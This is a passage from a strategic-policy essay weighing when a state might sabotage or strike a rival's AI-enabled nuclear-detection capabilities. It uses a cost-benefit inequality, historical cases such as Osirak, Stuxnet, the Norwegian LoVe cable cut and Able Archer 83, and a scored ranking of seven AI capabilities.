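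The Iraq case differs from a dispute between nuclear powers because the United States expected to win quickly against an opponent that could not devastate American cities. China or Russia could not expect the same if it attacked an American project.

### A test for preventive action

A government can organise its decision with a simple inequality. Preventive action pays when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *r* × *W* + *K*

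- *s* is the chance that the action stops the programme.
- *q* is the risk that the rival will disarm the state if it does nothing.
- *L* is the loss if the rival disarms it.
- *r* is the risk that the action causes a war.
- *W* is the cost of that war.
- *K* is the direct cost of the action, such as money, lost aircraft or sanctions.

The left side is the expected loss that the action would prevent, and the right side is the expected harm it would cause. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose *L* and *W* are both 100, *K* is 0 and *s* is 0.5.

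If *q* is 0.10, the benefit of acting is 0.5 × 0.10 × 100, or 5. That is less than the expected loss of 10 from an open strike with a 10% risk of war, but more than the expected loss of 1 from sabotage with a 1% risk. If countermeasures such as tunnels and decoys reduce *q* to 0.01, the benefit falls to 0.5, which is less than the expected loss from either option.

The table changes one input at a time from the case where *q* is 0.10.

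| Input | The strike starts to pay if it is | Sabotage stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the programme (*s* = 0.5) | Never; certain success only breaks even | Below 0.10 |
| Risk of being disarmed (*q* = 0.10) | Above 0.20 | Below 0.02 |
| Loss if disarmed (*L* = 100) | Above 200 | Below 20 |
| Risk of war (*r* = 0.10 or 0.01) | Below 0.05 | Above 0.05 |
| Cost of war (*W* = 100) | Below 50 | Above 500 |
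| Direct cost (*K* = 0) | Never | Above 4 |

If being disarmed and fighting a war are equally bad, and the direct cost is negligible, the test reduces to *s* × *q* > *r*, meaning that the action must reduce the risk of being disarmed by more than it raises the risk of war. Better bombs or malware cannot make an attack worthwhile if the original threat is small.

A government can easily overestimate *q*. In the earlier example of 55 dispersed weapons, a worried defender estimated an 18% chance that a strike would destroy its whole force. But *q* also depends on whether the rival would decide to strike. If it would do so in one out of 20 such cases, *q* is only 0.009. The benefit of acting is then 0.45, which is too small to justify even sabotage.

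The risk of political coercion can reverse this result. Suppose the rival would use a working system for coercion in half of all cases, and that the state would lose 20 by giving in. The chance of coercion is then 9%, and sabotage prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.09 × 20, or 0.9. Adding the 0.45 from a possible disarming strike brings the benefit to 1.35, which is enough for sabotage to pass. In this example, avoiding a worse future peace contributes twice as much to the benefit as avoiding an attack, as Fearon's argument would suggest.

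An option can pass the test without being the best one available. Suppose a strike would stop the programme 90% of the time and sabotage only 20% of the time, with the same risks of war as before. At a *q* of 0.10, the strike has a net value of −1 and sabotage 1. At a *q* of 0.20, the strike has a net value of 8 and sabotage only 3. A state that becomes more frightened might therefore move from sabotage to a strike, even if neither option has become safer.

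Sabotage is also riskier than it looks if the attacker has to repeat it. Ten operations, each with an independent 1% risk of war, carry a combined risk of almost 10%, about the same as the strike in the example. An operation that only delays the programme helps only until the rival recovers, unless the attacker uses the time to protect its own forces. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly doubt that a world where states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage would be stable, unless states could see those projects clearly and reliably disrupt them.

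### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

The closest historical parallels are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes, because those programmes also threatened to change the balance of power after a delay. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of states targeting nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way.

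The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water, a material used in some reactors. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied bombing in November 1943 set back production by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment to Germany.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known peacetime case. Iran had bombed the reactor in 1980 without doing much damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, then refused further help to Iraq's nuclear programme. But Iraq began a more determined secret effort to build a bomb, and was close to being able to do so when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. The raid may therefore have increased the threat of an Iraqi bomb.

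In the 1991 war, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others because it did not know where they were, or that they existed. Hidden facilities therefore lower *s* even for an attacker that controls the air.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the US Air Force but feared the political reaction to bombing a country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor that September. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed what remained. No war followed, though Israel could not have known beforehand that it would avoid one.

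Stuxnet shows that sabotage can avoid open war. Most analysts attribute the software to the United States and Israel and think it wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran did not start a war over it, but replaced the machines and later expanded its programme. Governments have also targeted nuclear scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. They warn that such attacks may provoke a backlash.

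On the night of 12 June 2025, Israel began striking Iran's nuclear facilities, military leaders and nuclear scientists, according to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* The United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years.

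Commentators disagreed about the wider effect. The security strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders everywhere would now have to consider that a secret weapons programme could lead to a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejected the idea that bombing offered a promising new kind of arms control. A government that saw Iran suffer for lacking a finished weapon might instead build one faster and in greater secrecy.

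The Iranian case also shows that a state may choose preventive action even when war is almost certain to follow. Israel must have expected Iran to fire back, so *r* was close to 1. Israel still accepted the war because Iran had no nuclear weapons and Israeli leaders considered an Iranian bomb a threat to their country's existence. *W* was therefore low compared with *L*. Against a nuclear power, *W* could be as high as *L* or higher.

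Other governments planned attacks but did not carry them out. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but it was cancelled at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, according to William Perry, then defence secretary. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for some years. In the 1970s Moscow asked for American help to attack a South African nuclear plant but did not get it.

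### What the statistics suggest

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them.

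In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, an article for a general audience, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) wrote that governments are much more likely to consider an attack if the target is a dictatorship, but rarely carry one out unless the two states have already fought each other. Outside ongoing wars, they counted only two strikes between 1941 and 2012, both by Israel against countries it had fought several times.

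Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news media implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. The 2025 strikes went against that forecast but partly fit the pattern behind it, because Israel and Iran had a history of violent conflict by then, having fired missiles directly at each other twice in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted that bombing would work poorly because Iran had spread its programme over many sites and could rebuild them.

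The finding about retaliation is harder to interpret. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences, and India's restraint partly to fear of condemnation. Such concerns might have little effect on whether a government considers an attack but still affect its final decision. There are also few cases, and most of the targets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A government that risked Iraqi or Syrian retaliation would not necessarily risk a nuclear strike on its own capital.

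An attack on an American AI project would fit this pattern badly. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. If the United States led in narrow AI for finding nuclear weapons, China or Russia would have to attack a democracy that has thousands of nuclear warheads. In the nearest precedent, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. This precedent is weak because Iraq was already at war and losing.

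A Chinese project would be more like the earlier targets in that China is not a democracy and fought the United States in Korea. But China has nuclear weapons, and the United States has already had to decide whether to stop it from getting them.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct American planning before China's first nuclear test. President Kennedy feared that the test might be the worst event of the 1960s. An official recalled him wondering aloud whether an unmarked plane could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

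His administration drew up contingency plans for air attacks, discussed a raid by Taiwanese commandos and tried to recruit the Soviet Union for joint action, but Moscow refused. The military also studied the use of American nuclear weapons. As late as 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

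Kennedy's advisers had explored using force against China's nuclear program without thoroughly analyzing the threat it posed. The case for attacking weakened in late 1963, when Robert Johnson of the State Department studied that threat more closely. He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability would neither seriously threaten American interests nor change the balance of power in East Asia. He also expected serious political damage if Washington acted without Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, faced an election and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

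China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were startled to learn that it used enriched uranium. A raid aimed mainly at plutonium production would therefore have missed the material in China's first bomb. Officials kept discussing force in the following months, but the top leaders no longer considered force practical unless China attacked its neighbours. They settled for watching the programme and trying to slow it through trade controls.

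When the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1964, China did not yet have a nuclear weapon, so Washington had less to fear from retaliation than it would today. The United States still decided it could accept losing its advantage. Soviet leaders faced a harder choice five years later, because by then China had a small arsenal.

### Moscow and Beijing in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops killed about 50 Soviet soldiers on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and more clashes followed. That August, CIA's *The USSR and China* (1969), an assessment by several American intelligence agencies, noted that the growing Chinese nuclear threat gave Moscow a reason to attack soon rather than in several years. Fearon's declining state has the same incentive. The agencies did not think an attack likely, but saw some chance that Moscow would believe it could destroy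 China's nuclear and missile sites without getting into a long war.

Six days after the assessment, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official how the United States would react to such a strike. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of the conversation. The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack below 50%. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

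It is unclear whether Moscow was preparing an attack or only trying to frighten Beijing. CNA, an American research organisation, describes the hints of a nuclear strike as part of a strategy to force China into talks about the border. Chinese leaders began to take the threat seriously when they learned that Soviet officials were asking foreign governments about a strike. They put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so, and left Beijing. Talks began in October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

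The Soviet threat to attack China helped bring about negotiations, but it created a serious risk of accidental war and left China with its weapons. It also gave Beijing a reason to seek better relations with Washington, the Soviet Union's main opponent. State Department specialists had pointed out that a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had reportedly warned that China would answer an attack with a war without boundaries.

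In 1969 China had a tiny arsenal and few nuclear sites compared with a modern great power. If Moscow did hold back mainly because it feared a wider war, a state considering an attack on American or Chinese AI facilities today should fear one even more. The case also shows that a state can use the threat of preventive action to bring about negotiations, which may be more attractive than attacking.

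### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in trucks and driven close to their targets. One base was in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

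Russia responded to Ukraine's attack on its bombers with heavy conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. Its official policy allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on critical sites that undermined its ability to retaliate with them, but it did not treat the loss of the bombers as such a case. Ukraine's attack shows that a state without nuclear weapons can damage part of a nuclear power's strategic forces without setting off a nuclear response, and that an attacker can smuggle cheap weapons within reach of bombers based far from a front line.

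Russia had invaded Ukraine more than three years before the attack, and its bombers were firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine was trying to stop attacks that were already happening, so its own attack was not preventive in the sense that matters here. Because the war was already under way, Ukraine risked making it nuclear rather than starting it.

The attack also did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because the drones left its land-based missiles and submarines untouched. Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how it would react if it thought an attack was the start of an attempt to disarm it. It is also weak evidence of how it would react to an attack on computers or researchers, whose loss would not immediately weaken any nuclear force.

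Even if the case were closer to the one at issue, a single peaceful outcome would be weak evidence about *r*. An attack with a 50% chance of causing nuclear use would still cause none half the time. Observers would need to see about 29 comparable attacks without a war to be 95% confident that the risk was below 10%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it was below 1%. In the worked example, action is justified at a 1% risk of war but not at 10%, so a government cannot tell from history whether the risk is low enough to act.

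## What a rival could observe, misread and attack

To sabotage a rival's detection system, a government has to know that the system exists and roughly how well it works. It may be able to see the rival's satellites, seabed cables and drones, but the software that turns their data into targets is a set of files, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the classifier works.

### What outsiders could see

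To find missile submarines across an ocean, a navy would need survey ships to map the water, cable ships to lay hydrophones, and probably many drones. Outsiders can watch much of this work and may also read about the research. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research effort to build ocean datasets and train software that could outperform people at tracking. Knowing about the project would not tell an outsider how well the software performed at sea.

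Even seabed equipment can stay hidden for years. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* reports that Western companies spent about a decade selling sonars, underwater robots, cables and research vessels to a Cypriot firm with secret links to a Russian defence contractor. The equipment, worth more than $50 million, was for Harmony, Russia's sensor network in the Barents Sea. Naval News' *Russia’s Harmony Network* places it in an arc from Murmansk past Novaya Zemlya to Franz Josef Land. Western navies may have known about the network before journalists did, but the sellers apparently did not know what they were helping build.

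Satellites are harder to hide. Other states can detect each launch, follow the satellite's orbit and calculate how often it passes over a particular road. But if the owner installed a better classifier on the ground, satellites that a rival had tolerated for years could suddenly become much more dangerous.

Outsiders might see almost no sign of an AI system for penetrating command networks. A government would know that its rival had capable AI models and skilled hackers, but several states have both. If it found traces of an intruder in its own networks, it might not be able to tell whether AI had helped.

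A threatened government can therefore attack the visible parts of a detection system, but those parts may not look threatening until the system is nearly complete. The government may fear hidden parts at any time, without evidence that they exist. Suppose a state launches 10 radar satellites a year until it has 50, the minimum MacDonald thought necessary for tracking launchers. In the first year, a rival would have few satellites to attack and little evidence of their purpose. By the fifth year the purpose would be clearer, but destroying five satellites would delay the programme by only about six months. If cheap manufacturing let the owner launch 100 a year, the same attack would delay the programme by about 18 days.

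### Physical targets

The table gives rough judgements for each class of target, because there have been too few attacks on such systems to measure either the delay or the risk.

| Target | Likely delay | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed sensors and cables | Months to years | Fairly low if the damage could be an accident; high if the sensors protect missile submarines |
| Satellites | Days to years, depending on how many are lost and how fast the owner can replace them | High, especially if they also warn of nuclear attack |
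| Drones | Days for one drone, months for a fleet | Low for a single drone with no crew |
| Data links | Hours to weeks if other routes exist | Moderate; very high if nuclear orders use the same links |
| Computing sites | Months or more for new training; little for a finished classifier with copies elsewhere | Moderate for covert interference; very high for an open strike on home territory |

An attacker may overestimate the disruption from a damaged data link by assuming that it lasts until the link is repaired. Robertson and Bennett (2024), in an investigation for Bloomberg, describe damage to one of two cables serving a large satellite ground station on Svalbard, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago. The cable failed in January 2022. Its operator found a workaround within a couple of weeks but did not replace the damaged section until June 2023, 17 months after the failure.

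Computing sites are poor targets for a different reason. Training a classifier may take a large data centre, but the result is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere. Destroying the data centre would delay the next version without disabling the current one. Covert interference might do more damage if the owner failed to notice it, but the attacker would also struggle to learn whether it had worked, and so might remain as frightened as before.

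Attacks on drones are the least likely to kill anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later after Washington protested. That drone was gathering ocean data in peacetime. A drone found near a missile submarine would cause more alarm, and Baker warns that misreading a rival's drones there could lead to false alarms and escalation.

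### The Norwegian cable

The best-documented case resembling sabotage of a submarine-detection system happened off northern Norway. Norway's Institute of Marine Research uses hydrophones and other seabed sensors at the Lofoten-Vesterålen Ocean Observatory (LoVe) to study fish, whales and the changing ocean. The sensors could also record submarines. According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Surveillance cables mysteriously cut*, all sound and images went first to Norway's defence research institute. The defence institute told Robertson and Bennett that it was trying to hide the movements and sounds of Norwegian and allied vessels, not to detect Russian ones. But the Barents Observer reported that the cable also collected intelligence for the Norwegian armed forces.

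The data stopped on 3 April 2021. Months later, an inspection with an underwater robot showed that equipment had come away from one of the cable's connection points and that more than four kilometres of cable were missing. That November, researchers found about three kilometres of it, up to 11 kilometres from its original position. The Institute of Marine Research (2021) thought a vessel had most likely dragged it there. Researchers found that the end had been cut cleanly, and police tests confirmed that someone had used a power tool.

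Transponder records showed that a Russian trawler, the Saami, had crossed the cable at least four times and was directly above it when the signal failed. Its crew told police they had noticed nothing, and its owner denied any involvement. Ronny Jørgensen, the police prosecutor, concluded that whoever cut the cable did so deliberately. But he also considered an innocent explanation, that the crew might have caught the cable in their net and cut it to free themselves. He closed the case as unsolved in October 2022.

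The transponder records are also inconclusive, because another ship might have been there with its transponder off. NewsInEnglish.no pointed out that saboteurs would probably have switched off their transponder, whereas the Saami's was on. Katarzyna Zysk of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies still considers deliberate damage very likely. She suggests that Russia may have wanted to weaken Norwegian and NATO intelligence gathering, train its saboteurs, or remind Oslo that its undersea equipment is vulnerable. The evidence establishes that someone cut the cable and that Norway lost the data, but not who did it or why. No public evidence connects the incident to AI or to fears for Russia's missile submarines.

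The Institute of Marine Research's *Data collection in LoVe is up and running again* reports that the inner part of the observatory took more than a year to restart after the damage. By July 2024 the government had approved about $5.4 million for repairs, but the researchers had decided not to replace the missing section. They planned to use battery-powered recorders instead, which can send only a fraction of the data wirelessly. A navy that needed the sensors to protect its country would probably have repaired them much sooner.

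Norway left the case to the local police instead of treating it as a national security matter. Sissel Rogne, then director of the marine institute, thought officials did not want to antagonise Russia. Uncertainty about who is to blame can therefore help limit escalation, though Norway had far less at stake than a state that feared for its nuclear forces.

Uncertainty can also lead a government to mistake an accident for sabotage. Swedish authorities seized a ship on suspicion of cable sabotage, but the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) attributes the damage to bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. Investigators had questioned people and analysed the ship's black box and video of its anchor falling. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might have to decide whether damage was deliberate before anyone could do this work.

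### The sensors found around Britain

In April 2025 the Sunday Times reported that the Royal Navy had found Russian sensors on the seabed around Britain and that others had washed ashore (AFP, *UK finds underwater suspected Russian nuke spy sensors*, 2025). Military and intelligence chiefs believed Russia had planted them to gather information about Britain's four missile submarines.

There is little public evidence about the Russian sensors reportedly found off the U.K. coast. Meduza's *Russian sensors found off U.K. coast may have tracked nuclear submarines* (2025) says that a newspaper's sources included former defence officials, senior military personnel and outside experts, and that the military had recovered the sensors over several years. Meduza attributes the conclusion about their purpose to the Ministry of Defence, but The Independent wrote that the government had not confirmed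 the discovery. These reports do not say whether the sensors ever detected a submarine or how they sent their data.

A few fixed sensors near a submarine's route out of port might record its sound, though they could not follow it across the Atlantic. Developers could use the recordings, which are otherwise scarce, to train a classifier. Britain has particular reason to worry because it relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent.

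Even so, there is no public sign that Britain attacked the Russian organisations behind the sensors. It recovered the devices it found, which removed the immediate problem without harming anyone. Britain responded to another Russian operation by publicly exposing it. In April 2026, the UK government's *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters* announced that British forces and their allies had tracked an attack submarine and specialised deep-sea vessels and had made sure the Russians knew it. RFE/RL's *London Says It Tracked Three Russian Submarines Near Critical Undersea Infrastructure* reports that the tracking lasted more than a month, that there was no reported damage, and that Russia denied threatening undersea infrastructure. Those vessels were near cables, so the case is weak evidence of what Britain would do if it thought Russia could follow its missile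 submarines.

### Believing too much and believing too little

A government may act against a rival's AI capability that does not work, or fail to notice one that does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes similar errors among AI users, who overestimate a technology in "hype periods" and underestimate it in "trust gaps". A government judging a rival's AI is even more likely to be wrong because it cannot test the system.

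Intelligence analysts face the same trade-off as sonar operators between false alarms and missed threats. Suppose a government hears 100 claims of detection breakthroughs, five of them real. Its analysts raise the alarm about four of the five, but also about 19 of the 95 exaggerated claims, so four of their 23 warnings, or 17%, are right. With stricter standards, they might raise the alarm about two real breakthroughs and two exaggerated ones. Half their warnings would then be right, but they would miss three of the five real breakthroughs.

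Many people have reasons to exaggerate the threat to submarines. A state may want its enemies to keep their submarines away, researchers may want funding, and officials in the threatened country can use an alarming claim to argue for a bigger budget. Chinese articles have claimed that an undersea network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, and that claim might help keep those submarines away whether or not it is true.

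However, a state with a real breakthrough has a strong reason to hide it. A government that dismissed every public claim because most are inflated could be as slow to recognise a real threat as the Soviet Union was with American sonar, especially if the discovery was never made public.

Protective measures are a safer response to this uncertainty than sabotage. Decoys and extra launchers will have some value even if the feared system turns out to be useless, because the rival may build a better one later. Sabotaging a useless system gains the attacker nothing and still risks war.

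### Soviet fears of a surprise attack

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad had to look for clues such as lights on late in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues doubted the danger but reported the clues anyway because Moscow had asked for them. The search was meant to keep Moscow from missing a real attack, but it also encouraged officers to supply false evidence of one.

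The fears had some basis in new weapons. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which were accurate and could reach their targets within minutes. Soviet officials feared that the missiles could hit Moscow and kill the leadership before it could respond. Washington gave their range as about 1,800 kilometres, which would have left Moscow just out of reach, but Soviet planners had no reason to trust an American figure and may have overestimated what the missiles could do.

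In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed its procedures for ordering nuclear strikes in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board concluded that the danger had been serious. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that later accounts exaggerated the crisis.

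On either view, Moscow responded to its fear by spying more and raising its alert level, and did not attack the American programmes that worried it. However, Pershing II was a finished weapon that Moscow could observe, and destroying the missiles would have meant attacking NATO territory. A frightened government today might consider secret sabotage of software less dangerous than such an attack.

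### How ordinary naval war could threaten the deterrent

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a conventional campaign could damage an opponent's nuclear forces even if nobody had decided to attack them. His example was a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe. NATO would want to sink Soviet attack submarines before they could reach the Atlantic convoys, most naturally near their bases. Soviet missile submarines used the same waters. As these were lost too, Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it.

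Posen thought this would be worse because military organisations prefer to attack and civilian leaders often know too little about the military's plans to restrain it. He also thought that, in the confusion of war, the victim would have to guess why it was losing submarines and would have reason to assume the worst.

Suppose four missile submarines and 12 attack submarines share a bastion, and the enemy sinks eight of the 16 without being able to tell them apart. Even if the enemy commander wanted to sink only attack submarines, the defender would lose two of the four missile submarines on average, and would have a 96% chance of losing at least one.

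Better AI could help by letting hunters recognise missile submarines and leave them alone, but the same classifier would also let the hunters target those submarines. The defender would have no way of knowing which orders the hunters had received.

Linton Brooks, a naval officer who defended the US Navy's 1986 strategy of attacking Soviet bastions, argued that Soviet leaders expected to lose missile submarines in a conventional war and were unlikely to start a nuclear war over them. The war never happened, so neither view was tested. Brooks's argument also depends on the victim keeping enough other weapons, so a state without large land-based forces might react differently.

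The danger remains, although Stefanick finds that high-level American strategy documents no longer call for attacks on missile submarines. Stefanick quotes a 2020 article by Bradford Dismukes saying that the US Navy had recently let it be known that it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions. In 2018 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that China's missile submarines were a capability that "must be countered". Stefanick notes that the commander might have meant missile defence, submarine hunting or both. A Chinese planner would have to consider the more threatening meaning.

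Posen's argument also applies to attacks on sensors. If NATO disabled part of Harmony so that its submarines could fight a conventional war in the Barents Sea, Russia would lose equipment that protects its missile submarines. The damage might be easy to repair, but Russian leaders would have to decide within days or even hours whether NATO meant to attack the missile submarines next.

### Signs that a government fears for its forces

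A frightened government would probably protect its weapons first, so the earliest signs might be changes in how it operates them. Missile submarines might stay closer to home with more escorts, and launchers might leave their garrisons more often. China might start keeping warheads on its missiles in peacetime, which would be a major change. Satellites could reveal some of these changes, although netting and tunnels would hide others.

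Changes in launch procedures would be more worrying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a state that feared losing its leaders in an attack might, in theory, automate its early warning, give commanders advance authority to launch, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Outsiders might learn about the vehicles from tests but not hear about the delegated authority for decades.

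Each of these changes could have another explanation, such as a long-planned modernisation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a government fears for its forces, and then sees a change that a fearful government would be three times as likely to make as an unafraid one. The chance rises to 25%. Three such changes would raise it to 75%, but only if they were independent. If all three came from a plan that the government had adopted years before the rival's detection programme began, they would be weak evidence of fear.

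Other signs would suggest that the government was considering preventive action. Its spies might concentrate on one sensor network and the people who run it, or its officials might declare that certain sensors threaten the country's survival. It would be a serious warning if officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike, as Soviet officials did in 1969. A proposal for a submarine sanctuary would also suggest that the government was afraid, but that it still hoped to negotiate.

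## Ranking this trigger against other AI capabilities

A government that fears for its nuclear forces will probably fear other uses of AI too, and it has a limited number of spies and saboteurs. It might first target AI that finds submarines, tracks launchers or penetrates command networks, depending on what else its rival is building.

### Seven capabilities compared

The table compares these three threats with four others from the perspective of a Chinese government watching American projects, because China relies heavily on mobile launchers and is behind in AI. The scores are rough judgements from 1 to 5, and a higher score always means a stronger push towards preventive action. A capability therefore scores 5 in the fourth column if China would have almost no way to counter it, and 5 in the sixth if China could sabotage it with little danger of war.

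| Capability | Loss feared | Speed of arrival | Visibility | Few countermeasures | Target worth hitting | Low risk of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Tracking mobile launchers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Penetrating command networks | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Missile defence | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Designing pathogens | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
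| Cyberattack on civilian infrastructure | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| General AI that speeds its own development | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

General AI ranks highest by the loss China would fear, because it might produce any of the other capabilities. Truck-borne missiles carry nearly half of China's assigned warheads, and submarines carry about an eighth. An attack on command networks would affect the whole force but would probably only delay retaliation. Missile defences could stop missiles that survive a first strike, whatever launched them. A pathogen or a long blackout could kill huge numbers of people but would leave China able to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, similarly distinguishes "subnuclear" superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, from weapons that upset the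 nuclear balance.

These capabilities could become threats at different speeds. Ocean sensors and interceptors take years to build. Better software could quickly make existing satellites more dangerous to launchers, and an intruder can exploit a newly found network flaw at once. A pathogen still needs laboratory work after someone has designed it. For general AI, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even a tenfold overall gain would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

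**Visibility.** Visible projects score higher because they are easier to target, although Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that a partly hidden project can also provoke an attack. Missile defence is the easiest to see because it involves public budgets, tests and launches. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the progress of the AI inside it. Hacking tools and pathogen research may have almost no visible signs.

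**Countermeasures.** China can counter detection with decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines, and missile defence with more missiles. Power and water companies are slower to protect themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some run flawed software for years because they cannot interrupt service or because the developer has gone out of business. New vaccines would probably arrive after a pathogen had spread. The main peaceful answer to a rival's general AI is to catch up with it.

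AI capabilities differ in whether they offer a target worth attacking. Training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which gives a saboteur a large target. Damage to seabed sensors can last for months or years, whereas losing one satellite may hardly matter. A hacking tool is a file that its owner can copy, so destroying one copy may not eliminate it. A pathogen programme needs a laboratory, but a small one may be enough.

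Interference with satellites or missile defences probably carries a greater risk of war than a corrupted training run or a broken seabed cable, which might pass for an accident. Such interference is more likely to look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

General AI leads by six points, but only three points separate the other six capabilities, so small changes in the scores would reorder them. The ranking depends even more on the weights. If loss counts three times as much as each other criterion, general AI has 33 points, command penetration and missile defence have 25 each, and launcher tracking has 24. Pathogens and civilian cyberattack follow with 22 each, and submarine finding comes last with 18.

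If feasibility matters most, and visibility, the target and the risk of war each count three times, general AI still leads with 43. Missile defence follows with 37, submarine finding with 32, launcher tracking with 30, pathogens with 28, command penetration with 27 and civilian cyberattack with 26. Command penetration falls from joint second to sixth because a government that feared it would have little to attack.

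The first set of weights better shows what a government fears, and the second what it might do in response. Both depend on the country. Britain's whole deterrent is at sea, so it would give submarine finding a 5 for loss, raising that capability's loss-weighted total from 18 to 27. Launcher tracking would barely threaten Britain.

The two threats to civilians also involve different attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Sabotaging an American AI project would do little to stop such a group unless the project was about to release a dangerous model to the public. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China could cooperate against terrorists who use AI to make biological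 weapons, since both would fear them.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Apart from general AI, missile defence ranks first or ties for first under all three sets of weights. To protect a country from ICBMs, a defence must detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them within about half an hour. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American defences would probably work against a single ICBM but do much worse against a barrage.

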